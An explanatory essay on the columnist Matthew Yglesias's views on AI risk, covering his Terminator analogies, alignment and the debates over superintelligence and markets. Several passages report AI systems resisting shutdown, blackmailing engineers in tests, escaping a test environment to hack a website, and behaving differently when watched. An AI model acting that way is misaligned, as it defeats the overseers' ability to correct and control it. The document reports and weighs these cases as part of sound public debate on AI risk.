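# Matthew Yglesias on AI Risk and AI Policy

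## Who Yglesias is and how he came to write about AI risk

Matthew Yglesias, born in New York in 1981, is an American political columnist who writes Slow Boring, a newsletter about politics and public policy. Since 2021 he has argued that advanced AI has a real chance of causing a catastrophe, and that politicians and voters should take that chance seriously. He comes to the subject from outside the field. His degree is in philosophy, and most of what he has published in more than twenty years is about housing, economic growth and how Democrats can win elections.

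### Career and politics

Yglesias started blogging in early 2002, as an undergraduate at Harvard, and then held staff jobs at *The American Prospect*, *The Atlantic*, the Center for American Progress (a liberal think tank) and *Slate*. In 2014 he founded Vox, a news site that specialises in explaining the background to events, with Ezra Klein and Melissa Bell. He left in November 2020 because he wanted more freedom to challenge the outlook of young college graduates in his profession, and he started the newsletter Slow Boring the same month. The name comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who in 1919 described politics as a slow boring of hard boards. By 2024 the newsletter was reportedly earning him at least $1.4 million a year. One reason his views on AI matter is that people who make policy read him. In 2021 his Twitter account was among those that Biden administration staff most commonly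 followed.

Yglesias is a moderate, growth-minded Democrat. He has long supported the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which wants cities to allow more housing, and Klein gives him much of the credit for making that position popular. His book *One Billion Americans* (2020) argues that the United States should raise its population to a billion, through immigration and more help for families, to counterbalance China. He favours free trade, and in May 2025 he criticised Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut for steering Democrats towards left-wing populism.

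After a garment factory building collapsed in Dhaka in 2013, Yglesias argued in a column that Bangladesh should have looser workplace safety standards than rich countries because it could not afford theirs. Many people attacked the column, but he stood by its main point. His record shows that he doesn't favor regulation out of habit, so his worry about AI carries a little more weight than the same worry from someone who already dislikes the technology industry.

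### The basic concepts

An older kind of AI system does one job, such as playing chess or finding faces in photographs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The worry begins with general systems. Yglesias accepts this distinction. In a 2022 newsletter post, *The case for Terminator analogies*, he wrote that nobody expects AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, to declare war on humanity.

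Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk published by the research group MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect it to follow soon after AGI. They reason that once computers can do a task at all, they have tended to pass the best humans quickly. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the comparison is less secure for work whose quality is hard to measure.

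Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building AI. Definitions for lay readers vary slightly. In a *Slate* newsletter explaining a resignation at the AI company Anthropic, Ian Prasad Philbrick (2026) describes an AI that refines its own code. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), describes the process more broadly, as powerful models building ever more powerful AI. The broader definition is more useful here because the new system need not be an edited copy of the old one. If each round also makes the next one faster, people have less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

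The alignment problem is how to build a highly capable AI whose goals and conduct stay acceptable to the people it affects. In Slow Boring, Yglesias illustrates it with an argument he quotes approvingly from specialists, about the law that forbids Isaac Asimov's fictional robots to let a human come to harm through inaction. A real machine that obeyed this law to the letter would have to interfere constantly, because every staircase, car journey and glass of wine carries some small risk to somebody, and people would stop running their own lives. If its makers wanted it to apply the law loosely, it would need a human sense of which risks are worth taking, which the law doesn't include.

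In this debate, catastrophic risk means the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Yglesias calls people who take it seriously "safetyists". In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) breaks their view into two claims: that AI capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way, and that this has a nontrivial chance of leading to human extinction. He applies "safetyist" both to people who would put that chance at 5 percent and to people who would put it at 85 percent.

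### How he met the subject

Yglesias traces his interest in AI risk to March 2021. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) recalls that Kelsey Piper came on *The Weeds* that month, a Vox policy podcast he was still hosting after leaving the site. Piper, a Vox staff writer, had already published a long article on AI as a threat to humanity. The topics listed for the episode, Vox's *An A.I. wrote this title*, were whether governments should regulate AI research more heavily or ban it, what future AI would bring, and whether it would turn out more like Skynet or more like Philip Morris. Skynet is the military AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. Philip Morris, the cigarette company, presumably stands for a more familiar danger, a profitable product that harms people.

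To ask about Skynet, Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2*, which he said had been a favourite film of his as a kid, and asked, "But like, is that for real?" Piper said that she didn't think AI risk looked much like *Terminator*. She thought the films had damaged serious work on the subject, because people who heard about AI risk pictured robots that come to loathe humanity and arrive with guns, and reasonably found this ridiculous.

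A pseudonymous author, skluug, transcribed the exchange for a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Skluug, who claimed no expertise, thought Piper should simply have said yes. Yglesias felt much the same. A year later he wrote that her negative reaction "never sat well with me", and he built his first newsletter post on the subject around skluug's argument. By then he also had a partial answer to the question about a ban. He thought that a ban on AI research by the United States alone would only pass the lead to China.

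Soon after the podcast, Yglesias talked with Holden Karnofsky, and this conversation may have mattered more. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Yglesias had known him for years and had always taken him very seriously, so Karnofsky's turn to AI made an impression. To explain that turn, Yglesias links to Karnofsky's essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. In it, Karnofsky defends researcher Ajeya Cotra's method for estimating when transformative AI might arrive, which compares the computing needed to train it with the computing done by brains and evolution. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still thought it useful for setting rough limits on the date.

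That argument is cautious, and Karnofsky still does not consider doom certain. He has since joined Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he says that humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible and yet has roughly even odds of a good outcome.

Yglesias did not start writing at once. The push came from a student who wanted a career in AI safety and complained that the subject wasn't on the radar of his classmates at a top school. The student thought that Yglesias, "as a takes guy", should do something about it. Yglesias replied that he thought the issue was serious but always struggled to find anything tractable to say about it. He has called his output since then dabbling, and he speaks of resisting an urge to let AI take over everything he writes. The pieces that bear most on the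 subject include these:

- April 12, 2022: *The case for Terminator analogies*, on whether the films are a good introduction to AI risk.
- August 22, 2024: *What the AI debate is really about*, on the habit of dividing people into "doomers" and optimists.
- December 26, 2025: *Cyborg Slow Boring*, answers to readers, including one about how he uses AI.
- February 18, 2026: *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block*, on writing about policy when AI's future is unclear.
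- April 6, 2026: *Journalists should use A.I. more*, on AI as a tool for newsrooms.
- September 10, 2026: *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, on AI investment and the economy.
- September 14, 2026: *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, on what AI company staff and governments should do.

The two September pieces appeared in the week after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained new models at Anthropic, quit over the danger he thought the industry was creating. According to Thompson, dozens of politicians in the United States and abroad responded by calling for new AI safety rules. Yglesias admits he missed the story at first. He had heard AI company employees express such fears for so long that another resignation didn't strike him as news.

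### His own use of AI

Yglesias's concern about AI risk doesn't come from dislike of the technology, which he tried early. For the 2022 post, he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from before ChatGPT, to write an essay on how *The Terminator* depicts AI risk. He joked afterwards that the best human opinion writers were still ahead.

By December 2025 Yglesias was using such systems for work, mainly to read up on subjects. He had language models write literature reviews, a job he used to give to a person. He found the results better in some ways and worse in some important ones, but far faster and cheaper. The savings mattered less to him than being able to order many more reviews, with less planning, and use them to explore a hunch before committing to a column. He also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to develop analogies he was considering. In the same set of answers, he named AI as the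 biggest non-political story that people weren't paying enough attention to, because most of them didn't appreciate how powerful the leading models were or how fast they were improving.

Claude also talks him out of ideas. In early 2026 he considered writing an article arguing that AI would reduce the demand for lawyers and accountants and so send talented people back into teaching. His wife and managing editor, Kate Crawford, asked whether the same process might reduce the value of a traditional education. Claude objected that teacher recruitment would take a long time to improve, and that AI would go on changing everything else in the meantime.

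In April 2026, Yglesias advised other journalists to use AI more, though he made an exception for himself. His strength is writing, and he writes fast, so he saw some risk and little benefit in having AI produce his prose. His advice was meant for excellent reporters who struggle to write. Newspapers used to pair them with editors or writing partners, but most can no longer afford to. If these reporters could load their notebooks and interviews into a language model and get story ideas back, they might do work that currently doesn't get done, especially on state and local government. Yglesias judges journalism much more by what it reveals than by how it is produced. He had also run his own experiment in automating local journalism.

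### What a generalist can add

In the September 14 post, Yglesias calls himself a generalist who writes about politics and claims only to be "reasonably well-informed" about the AI safety community. He is claiming to know what its members believe, why they take the jobs they do, and how they sound to outsiders. He has been talking to them since before the launch of ChatGPT.

He knows less about the technology itself, and he says so. He "kinda skimmed" *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Yglesias recommends to beginners. In April 2022 he called PaLM, a new Google language model, very impressive and a clear step towards more general skills, but he couldn't think of a practical application for it. ChatGPT, which was built on the same general kind of model, came out less than eight months later.

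But much of the dispute over AI is political, including whether a law would work, how rival governments would respond, and why voters don't believe a company that calls its own product dangerous. Yglesias has spent his career on questions like these. He also coined the term "pundit's fallacy" for the belief that a politician would become more popular by doing what the pundit wanted anyway. It's the mistake he is most likely to make himself, and it's worth keeping in mind when he advises politicians on AI.

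Yglesias has to rely on other people's judgement about whether recursive self-improvement is close and whether today's alignment methods will work in more capable systems. In 2022 he said he took AI risk seriously largely because many of the smartest people he had met did. Relying on others' judgement has misled him before. He supported the invasion of Iraq as a student, and in 2010 he attributed the mistake partly to misplaced trust in elites and to bad judgement about who deserves to be taken seriously.

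His AI contacts do have a better record than that. Safetyists told him to buy stock in the chip company Nvidia, and he made good money on it. Others suggested a job at Anthropic with stock, which would have paid too. But these successes bear on the first safetyist claim, that AI would become very powerful very fast, and not on whether it will cause extinction. Well-read generalists still disputed that first claim when the economist Brad DeLong replied to the writer's-block post. DeLong (2026), in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*, saw no evidence that society was being rapidly overturned, and compared Yglesias to Buridan's ass, the donkey in philosophy that cannot choose between two equal piles of hay.

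Yglesias seems to know the limits of his authority. In September he wrote that he wasn't trying to convert sceptics. He asked them only to argue about the risk itself rather than how odd the people who worry about it are.

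## What he thinks could go wrong, and why he explains it with The Terminator

Yglesias gave his fullest account of the risk in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an April 2022 Slow Boring post. He had seen the first two *Terminator* films dozens of times, and he thought most people remembered the wrong part, Arnold Schwarzenegger as an android who travels through time and gets into fights. Anyone who pictures that android when they hear AI risk compared to *The Terminator* will understandably think the speaker is an idiot. For Yglesias, the AI risk in the films is Skynet, the offscreen military computer that starts the nuclear war that sets up the plot.

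### Two accounts of Skynet

The films explain the war differently. In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, recalls that people trusted the new defence computers to run everything. The system then "got smart" and saw all humans as a threat, including the ones on its own side. Yglesias interprets this to mean that someone told Skynet to eliminate threats, and it counted everybody as a threat. Reese never mentions such an order, so Yglesias is adding the detail that makes the story a clear alignment failure.

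In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off. The military has handed its strategic decisions to Skynet, which learns so fast that the people in charge panic. Skynet fires missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Yglesias finds this version more sympathetic to the machine, since the humans really are a threat to it. "Skynet can't achieve its goals if it's dead, so it fights back," he writes.

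He doesn't emphasize the difference, but it affects what engineers would have to do. If Skynet misread an order, they would need to specify goals better. If it was defending itself, they would also need to build a machine that lets people stop it, because a machine can't pursue even a well-chosen goal while it is off.

*Terminator 3*, which Yglesias doesn't think is a great film, reveals that the heroes of the second film only delayed Skynet when they destroyed the research behind it. He considers this realistic because rival armies would carry on with the work, which is also why he thought an American ban would give China the lead. He concluded that somebody has to solve the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe.

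### The argument without the films

Yglesias doesn't number his premises, but there are four:

1. AI systems will become general and improve very fast.
2. Their makers will not fully understand what the systems are thinking, or why.
3. A system can do enormous harm in pursuit of a goal its makers gave it, and may resist shutdown.
4. People therefore have to work out how to make such a system safe before they build one.

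He focuses mostly on the speed of AI progress. He wrote that computing had a record of very rapid progress and that AI seemed to be moving quickly too. In the previous two weeks, a French program had beaten eight world champions at bridge, OpenAI had released DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and Google had released PaLM. These examples are now historical curiosities, as is GPT-3's essay on the films, which agreed with Yglesias. A reader who gave GPT-3 nearly the same request reported on Slow Boring that it had taken the opposite view.

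By February 2026 he had a different argument for expecting fast progress. In passages of the writer's-block post that DeLong quotes, Yglesias reports that people in the AI labs expect recursive self-improvement to bring exponential growth. If they are right, he wrote, the gap between GPT-5 and a GPT-7 in 2031 would be dramatically larger than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-5, and arguments about how good today's models are don't really matter.

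The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), writing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that many key innovations are still missing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and group it with electricity and the internet.

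But it is hard to know how many innovations are missing. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, had argued in his papers that AI lacked ingredients for deliberate reasoning. GPT-4 then made visible progress on such reasoning, and Bengio thought that probably nothing fundamental had changed except more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

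Yglesias mostly asserts the premise about understanding. He reasons that such a system is meant to think faster and better than people do, so people won't fully follow it. Specialists have said similar things about much weaker systems. In City Journal's *Something Like Fire*, the AI scientist Sam Bowman describes the millions of numbers inside ChatGPT and adds that "we just have no idea what any of it means". OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki warned in September 2026 that people's ability to monitor AI was eroding fast, according to the weekly roundup *AI 185 Preference Cascade*.

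It's possible to accept all of this and not worry, but the comparison with aspirin is only reassuring if the system has no plans of its own. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, because they could see what it did. A system with its own plans might behave differently when someone is watching, which aspirin doesn't do.

The premise about goals comes from Bostrom and other specialists, and Yglesias uses the films to illustrate it. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that sets out to make paperclips and uses up the whole planet in the process. Matthew Butterick explains in *Domination* that this requires only that people describe the job incompletely, not that the AI be sentient and evil. A related idea, which specialists call instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals can have the same reasons to protect themselves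 and remove whatever is in their way. Yglesias blurs this slightly when he writes that the real question about Skynet is whether a machine could learn that fast and become "self-aware", since the paperclip machine doesn't need to be self-aware.

A powerful AI may not need goals. In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*, Goldman (2026) describes Bengio's plan for a "Scientist AI", which would make honest predictions about the world without trying to please or persuade anybody, and could also monitor other systems. Three months earlier, in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported Bengio's warning about machines with "preservation goals". The two positions are consistent because Bengio is recommending a design that most leading companies have not chosen. They are building agents, systems that carry out tasks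 by themselves, and Bengio thinks the commercial pressure to do so is irresistible. If he is right about both the design and the pressure, the danger is avoidable, but companies may create it anyway.

Recent misconduct by AI systems gives the premise some support. Goldman notes that Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail engineers in certain test scenarios to prevent its shutdown, and Thompson describes OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment to hack the website Hugging Face. These cases show that AI systems sometimes resist shutdown or use means that nobody approved, but they don't show that an AI system could defeat people who were trying hard to stop it.

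Yglesias also takes from *Terminator 2* the claim that safety has to come first, because by the time the operators try to shut the machine down, it may be too late. This assumes a sudden jump in ability. Slashdot's *Is Concern About Deadly AI Overblown* (2023) reports that Hooker, the director of the research lab Cohere for AI, doubts there is an imminent threat to humanity. It also observes that talk of AI escaping control often assumes it will overcome its constraints quickly, like Skynet. If the change is gradual, engineers can learn from smaller failures, and the Hugging Face attack may be one. Safety measures are also difficult to design for a machine that doesn't exist yet. Bengio recalls this as one of the arguments that once kept him from giving the risk much weight.

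So this premise, as Yglesias states it, is the least secure of the four. A more modest version, that safety work has to keep up with what AI can do, is much easier to defend. Pachocki warned in September that safety work isn't keeping up.

### Whether the comparison helps

Yglesias chose the Terminator films because many people have seen them, while most will never read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote a short script for a party conversation in which a stranger asks an AI safety researcher whether the job is about something like the Terminator. The researcher replies "Basically!" and explains that the worry is Skynet deciding that humanity is the threat, not androids with shotguns.

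Many people who work on AI risk dislike the Terminator comparison. Piper thought it made the subject look ridiculous and preferred the comparison with Philip Morris. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible thought machines would spontaneously start wanting to hurt people.

Yglesias builds on skluug's answer that Skynet doesn't hate anybody either. Both are right about the plot, in which Skynet acts to preserve itself, much as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* turns on the crew when they discuss shutting it down. Critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, where the AI villain calls humanity a plague in a speech. Skluug also thought that a speaker who denies any likeness to *The Terminator* and then describes machines exterminating humanity will sound confused or evasive.

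That doesn't tell us whether the comparison persuades anyone. Readers of skluug's essay pointed out that busy officials and engineers decide very quickly whether an idea deserves a hearing, and might suppose that the speaker got the worry from a film. Others complained that the films place the danger in robot bodies and show humans winning fights against them. Skluug had already granted that the war looks too even, and that a real superintelligence might be "worse than Terminator". But one reader had found that mentioning the films made the risk feel real, and that listeners easily set the time travel aside. Another proposed testing different messages on focus groups, which would be better evidence than any of these anecdotes. Skluug later withdrew a charge that rejecting the comparison was "fundamentally dishonest".

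In January 2026, one of Yglesias's subscribers asked why AI would be an existential risk. The only straight answer the subscriber had found was that armies might give AI control of nuclear weapons, and the subscriber thought they could surely just not do that. Skynet naturally suggests the same conclusion, which is another problem with using it as an example. Yglesias (2026) began his reply, *Why A.I. might kill us*, with animals. He wrote that humans have pushed chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants towards extinction, mostly without malice. People had their own reasons for what they did, and the animals could not fight back effectively.

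This seems a better analogy, because it doesn't depend on a war or a weapon. He overstates it a little, since some dolphin species are still common. It also leaves out an important difference, since people choose how to train an AI, while elephants didn't design human beings. The dispute is over how much control that choice gives people.

Some AI researchers had the opposite complaint about the films, that they frighten people about something that won't happen. In *Why Terminator*, a 2019 BBC News article, Edward Grefenstette of Facebook called dangerous AGI "an unrealistic prospect" because recent progress still consisted of specific skills in controlled settings. Bengio told the BBC that the best systems couldn't control the body of a mouse, and that people's abuse of AI was the greater concern. In his reply to the article, Yglesias said that bodies were irrelevant, since a computer can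 obviously fire a missile, and that the limits of one-task programs didn't rule out a general one.

Events have since weakened the BBC article. Grefenstette's reason no longer holds now that language models can handle many kinds of task, and Bengio has changed his mind about the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has not changed his; he doesn't think today's systems pose a catastrophic risk. Yglesias also made a bad argument. He took complacent researchers' irritation as "good evidence" that worried researchers should embrace the films, but Piper and Yudkowsky were irritated too, and neither was complacent.

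Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks language of this kind did damage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he recalls that some of the least sensible voices in 2023 and 2024 used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and he says a backlash was inevitable. This is his impression, and his company has an interest in how people talk about AI.

Yglesias conceded in the 2022 post that the importance of mass awareness was "not obvious to me". For those who thought it did matter, he recommended more popular stories, such as a film of Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, which would give journalists a chance to explain why the laws of robotics fail. A Slow Boring reader pointed out that *I, Robot*, a Hollywood hit in 2004, had already featured the laws. If the film did raise public awareness of alignment, that awareness had faded by the time Yglesias's student complained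 that his classmates had never heard of the issue.

Films may do more when something real has just happened. Skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which helped win support for preparing against asteroids at a time when people had recently seen a comet hit Jupiter. The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation drew attention to AI in 2026, and Yglesias says both made the risk feel more real. He still defends the intuition behind films like *The Terminator*, writing that it is perfectly normal to sense that a superior non-human intelligence, whether alien or machine, could be very dangerous.

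### How likely he thinks it is

In September 2026, Yglesias summarized the safetyist thesis as the claim that AI will bring transformative acceleration, with a nontrivial chance of extinction. This version is shorter than his 2022 argument and doesn't rely on *The Terminator*. The 2022 premise about speed supports the claim of acceleration, and the other three premises are reasons to fear extinction.

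Yglesias separated the claims to answer the economist Tyler Cowen, who had challenged worried people to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias replied that acceleration is what matters to an investor. Safetyists and the most excited optimists therefore give similar advice, and some safetyists he knows recommend large bets on a rapid rise in the stock market. The opposite investment view is that AI is a bubble. He finds it "a little embarrassing" that the safetyist position isn't easier to tell apart from optimism. This similarity also makes share prices a poor test of the extinction claim, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out.

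He does not appear to have published a probability of his own. The 5 and 85 percent in that post illustrate what safetyists might believe. By DeLong's account of the February post, Yglesias finds it plausible both that AI will level off as one more big invention and that it will grow into a superintelligence that dominates the future, and he doesn't know which to expect. In August 2024, Yglesias wrote that powerful technologies can doom us "if, and only if, we plow ahead in a totally heedless way", and that nobody calls the supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". Any single probability would therefore have to include a guess about how heedless people will be.

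Expert estimates also vary. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that a 10 percent chance of extinction within 20 years is a reasonable number to give governments, but also as putting the existential threat at more than 50 percent. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from AI the way physicists did for the first atomic test in 1945. As Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) recounts, they calculated beforehand that the bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire, and they could trust the answer because they understood the nuclear reactions involved.

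Caution doesn't always require an exact probability. Bengio cites a 1939 disagreement between Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard over whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at 10 percent and thought the conservative response was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was more conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. Yglesias's reasoning is close to Szilard's. But the probability still matters, because a 5 percent chance of extinction would not justify all the sacrifices that an 85 percent chance would.

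## His disputes with people who doubt superintelligence

By August 2024, Yglesias had spent several months reading and talking about AI without writing about it, and he was starting to get annoyed that people kept describing the debate as "doomers" against optimists. In *What the AI debate is really about*, he rejected both labels. He thought the real division was between people who expect superintelligence and people who don't.

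### Doomers, optimists and normalizers

Yglesias objects to the word "doomer" because few of the people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed. He compares them to people who are very glad to have electricity but want the government to regulate it, because an unregulated power industry would cause deaths and air pollution on a scale nobody would accept. The comparison describes these people fairly, but it's less helpful as a guide to policy, because regulators could learn from decades of small accidents with electricity, and a power station can't resist being switched off, as an advanced AI might.

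Yglesias thinks most optimists who scoff at AI doom are really sceptics about AI, though a few accelerationists sincerely want machine intelligence to replace humanity. Some of the sceptics expect the bubble to burst. Others agree that AI is the latest Silicon Valley hype cycle, but they like the hype. He calls all these sceptics normalizers because they have the same opinions about AI that people have about any technology product. Some worry about biased algorithms, some want to get rich from a start-up, and some think journalists are too soft on founders. They had the same arguments about crypto and the metaverse.

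Unlike the old labels, this explains why an investor who loves AI and a critic who hates it can both dismiss the risk of extinction, since neither expects a machine that could cause it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to classify. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Researchers have to improve the methods, companies have to turn the methods into products, and then everyone else has to adopt the products, and each stage can only go so fast. They expect people to stay in charge throughout and to spend a growing part of their jobs controlling AI. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They recommend policies that promote resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do a lot of damage if AI turned out to be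 a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor are normalizers by Yglesias's test, and they chose the word "normal" for themselves. But they compare AI with electricity, as Yglesias does, so they don't think it is another metaverse. Yglesias's scheme combines two separate questions, how much AI will change the world and whether people will be able to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that AI will eventually change the world a great deal and that people will be able to control it.

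Their case for slow change is convincing about hospitals and law firms. It's weaker against recursive self-improvement, because the first organisation to adopt an AI that does AI research would be the company that built it, which wouldn't need to persuade anyone else to use it.

Other normalizers do fear specific harms from AI. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) dismisses rogue superintelligence but is deeply worried about cheap, AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure. As a software engineer, Duncan doesn't doubt that the technology works.

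### Writer's block and DeLong's reply

The same division got in the way in February 2026, when Yglesias was planning his article about teachers. He noted that American schools once employed many of the country's ablest women at depressed wages because those women had few other careers to choose from. As attitudes changed over several generations, women moved into other professions and the schools lost much of that talent. Yglesias thought AI might reverse this, because a teacher is harder to replace with a language model than someone whose job is mostly typing.

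He realized from Crawford's and Claude's objections that the article depended on a forecast of AI's progress. A state could plan for a better supply of teachers if AI levels off, but if AI keeps improving itself, nobody knows what pupils will need to learn or whether their parents will have work. In Slow Boring he concluded that medium-run policy questions in general "collapse into arguments about the future trajectory of A.I."

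He also noticed that most public arguments leave out that forecast. Sceptics such as Ross Barkan and John Ganz were arguing with enthusiasts such as Matt Bruenig and Marc Andreessen about how impressive the current models were. In the terms of his 2024 post, people on both sides of that argument could be normalizers.

Only subscribers can read the rest of the post, but DeLong summarises and quotes it. According to DeLong, Yglesias thought the AI of early 2026 was about equal to a generic literate person who has read very widely, which makes it a powerful research assistant and no more. Yglesias wasn't worried that AI companies would run out of training data, because synthetic data "works just fine". He also thought that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how to use computing power more efficiently without reducing the demand for it. But he could not turn his uncertainty into advice. He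 wrote that saying AI might be a golden opportunity to recruit a different sort of person into policing, or might mean that humanity would lose control of the planet, was "not a very good article".

DeLong, an economic historian, thinks Yglesias is agonising over a false choice. His reply is mostly history. He argues that humanity has had a collective mind for about 5,000 years, since writing allowed people to store knowledge outside their heads. He calls it the "Anthology Super-Intelligence" and considers it the only real superintelligence. By his rough figures, technology improved by perhaps 3 percent a century in the ancient world, 25 percent a century after Columbus, and 2 percent a year since 1875.

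Modern growth is very uneven. In each generation, about 80 percent of the economy becomes a quarter more efficient, while the other 20 percent becomes at least five times as efficient. (This is consistent with growth of 2 percent a year, which doubles an economy in 35 years, since 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.) People in that 20 percent lose their whole way of life. DeLong writes that this is now happening to the learned professions, including his own and Yglesias's. He compares them to the Spartan king Archidamus III, who saw a catapult and declared that man's bravery was finished.

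DeLong therefore sees AI as a better way to reach and recombine what humanity already knows. It lets people use databases in plain language and does statistical analysis on a huge scale. He considers both immensely valuable, but calls them "our tools, not our masters". He thinks people should still work on the next decade's problems and invest in those who will face later ones. Giving up, he says, is unhelpful and so "almost surely not rational".

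That last step doesn't work as an argument about what to believe, because whether AI will level off doesn't depend on whether columnists would find it convenient to know. It works better as advice about what to do, since some policies make sense either way. A city will need police officers next year whatever happens in 2035. DeLong's history also supports him less than he thinks. The rate of progress in it has jumped several times, which is a poor reason to rule out another jump. His warning about the company Yglesias keeps is stronger. DeLong recalls that Ezra Klein felt he was getting stupider by the day among San Francisco's crypto enthusiasts, and Yglesias similarly gets his forecast of exponential growth from people in the AI labs.

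Later results count against both men's descriptions of the technology. Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September that he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. That goes beyond the role of a research assistant, who doesn't make the professor unnecessary. Aaronson also thinks that the previous few weeks' news, sent back twenty years, would absolutely look like the start of a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology. DeLong could reply that a new proof only recombines existing mathematics, but so do most proofs by people.

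So the evidence makes the more dramatic of Yglesias's two futures look more likely. It doesn't settle whether people can stay in control, because a machine can prove theorems better than any mathematician and still be a tool. Daily life has also changed less than mathematics has. Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher and calls the singularity "wildly unevenly distributed". Narayanan and Kapoor would expect roughly this when AI methods advance faster than people adopt them.

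Yglesias's choice may also leave out a possible future in which AI improves steadily, without an intelligence explosion, and still ends up doing most intellectual work better than people do. The supply of teachers in 2040 would be just as hard to predict in that case. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should centre on whether recursive self-improvement is near. In September, Smith's newsletter had carried a guest post by Ramez Naam arguing that no intelligence explosion is imminent.

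### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, is not clearly one of the normalizers either. In August 2026, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much." Yet he expects its economic effects to be moderate. According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he argued in a keynote that human bottlenecks would limit AI's boost to annual growth to about half a percentage point, from 2 percent to 2.5. After 35 years, the economy would be about 19 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, a large gain but far smaller than a singularity would bring.

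Cowen thinks that people who fear catastrophe should invest accordingly. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he describes an informal debate in Berkeley where he asked people there whether they were short the market (betting that it would fall). Many insisted that they would have no chance to profit, because a deceptive AI would take everyone by surprise. Cowen replied that they were in effect predicting that no future evidence would persuade even a few more investors, which he saw as a sign of a weak argument.

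The worry has spread since then. Grossman (2026), a critic of the worry, writes in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that it went mainstream in September 2026. But an investor can accept the argument and still keep their shares, because selling them wouldn't help anybody survive.

Cowen made the challenge more specific in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a reply to the journalist Tom Chivers. He told worried people to buy "out of the money" put options, which cost little and pay off only if prices fall a long way. They could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these and keep the rest of their savings in shares. He reasoned that most bad scenarios would include some visible catastrophe before the end, and that they could collect on the options at that point. He dismissed their shares as "easy bets", because shares bought for a mistaken reason still earn a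 normal return.

One critic answered that AIs would control all the infrastructure before any human started to worry. Cowen pointed out in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that this critic was already worried. He argued that if one person can foresee the danger, others should notice it too as cyberattacks increase.

Yglesias argued in his September reply that the safetyist view implies buying AI stocks, but he predicted that this would not satisfy Cowen. To bet on a rising market, he had heard safetyists recommend out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay off only if the whole market rises a long way. The line "the end times portfolio is long" had already appeared in a 2024 post from the newsletter Model Thinking, which *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces.

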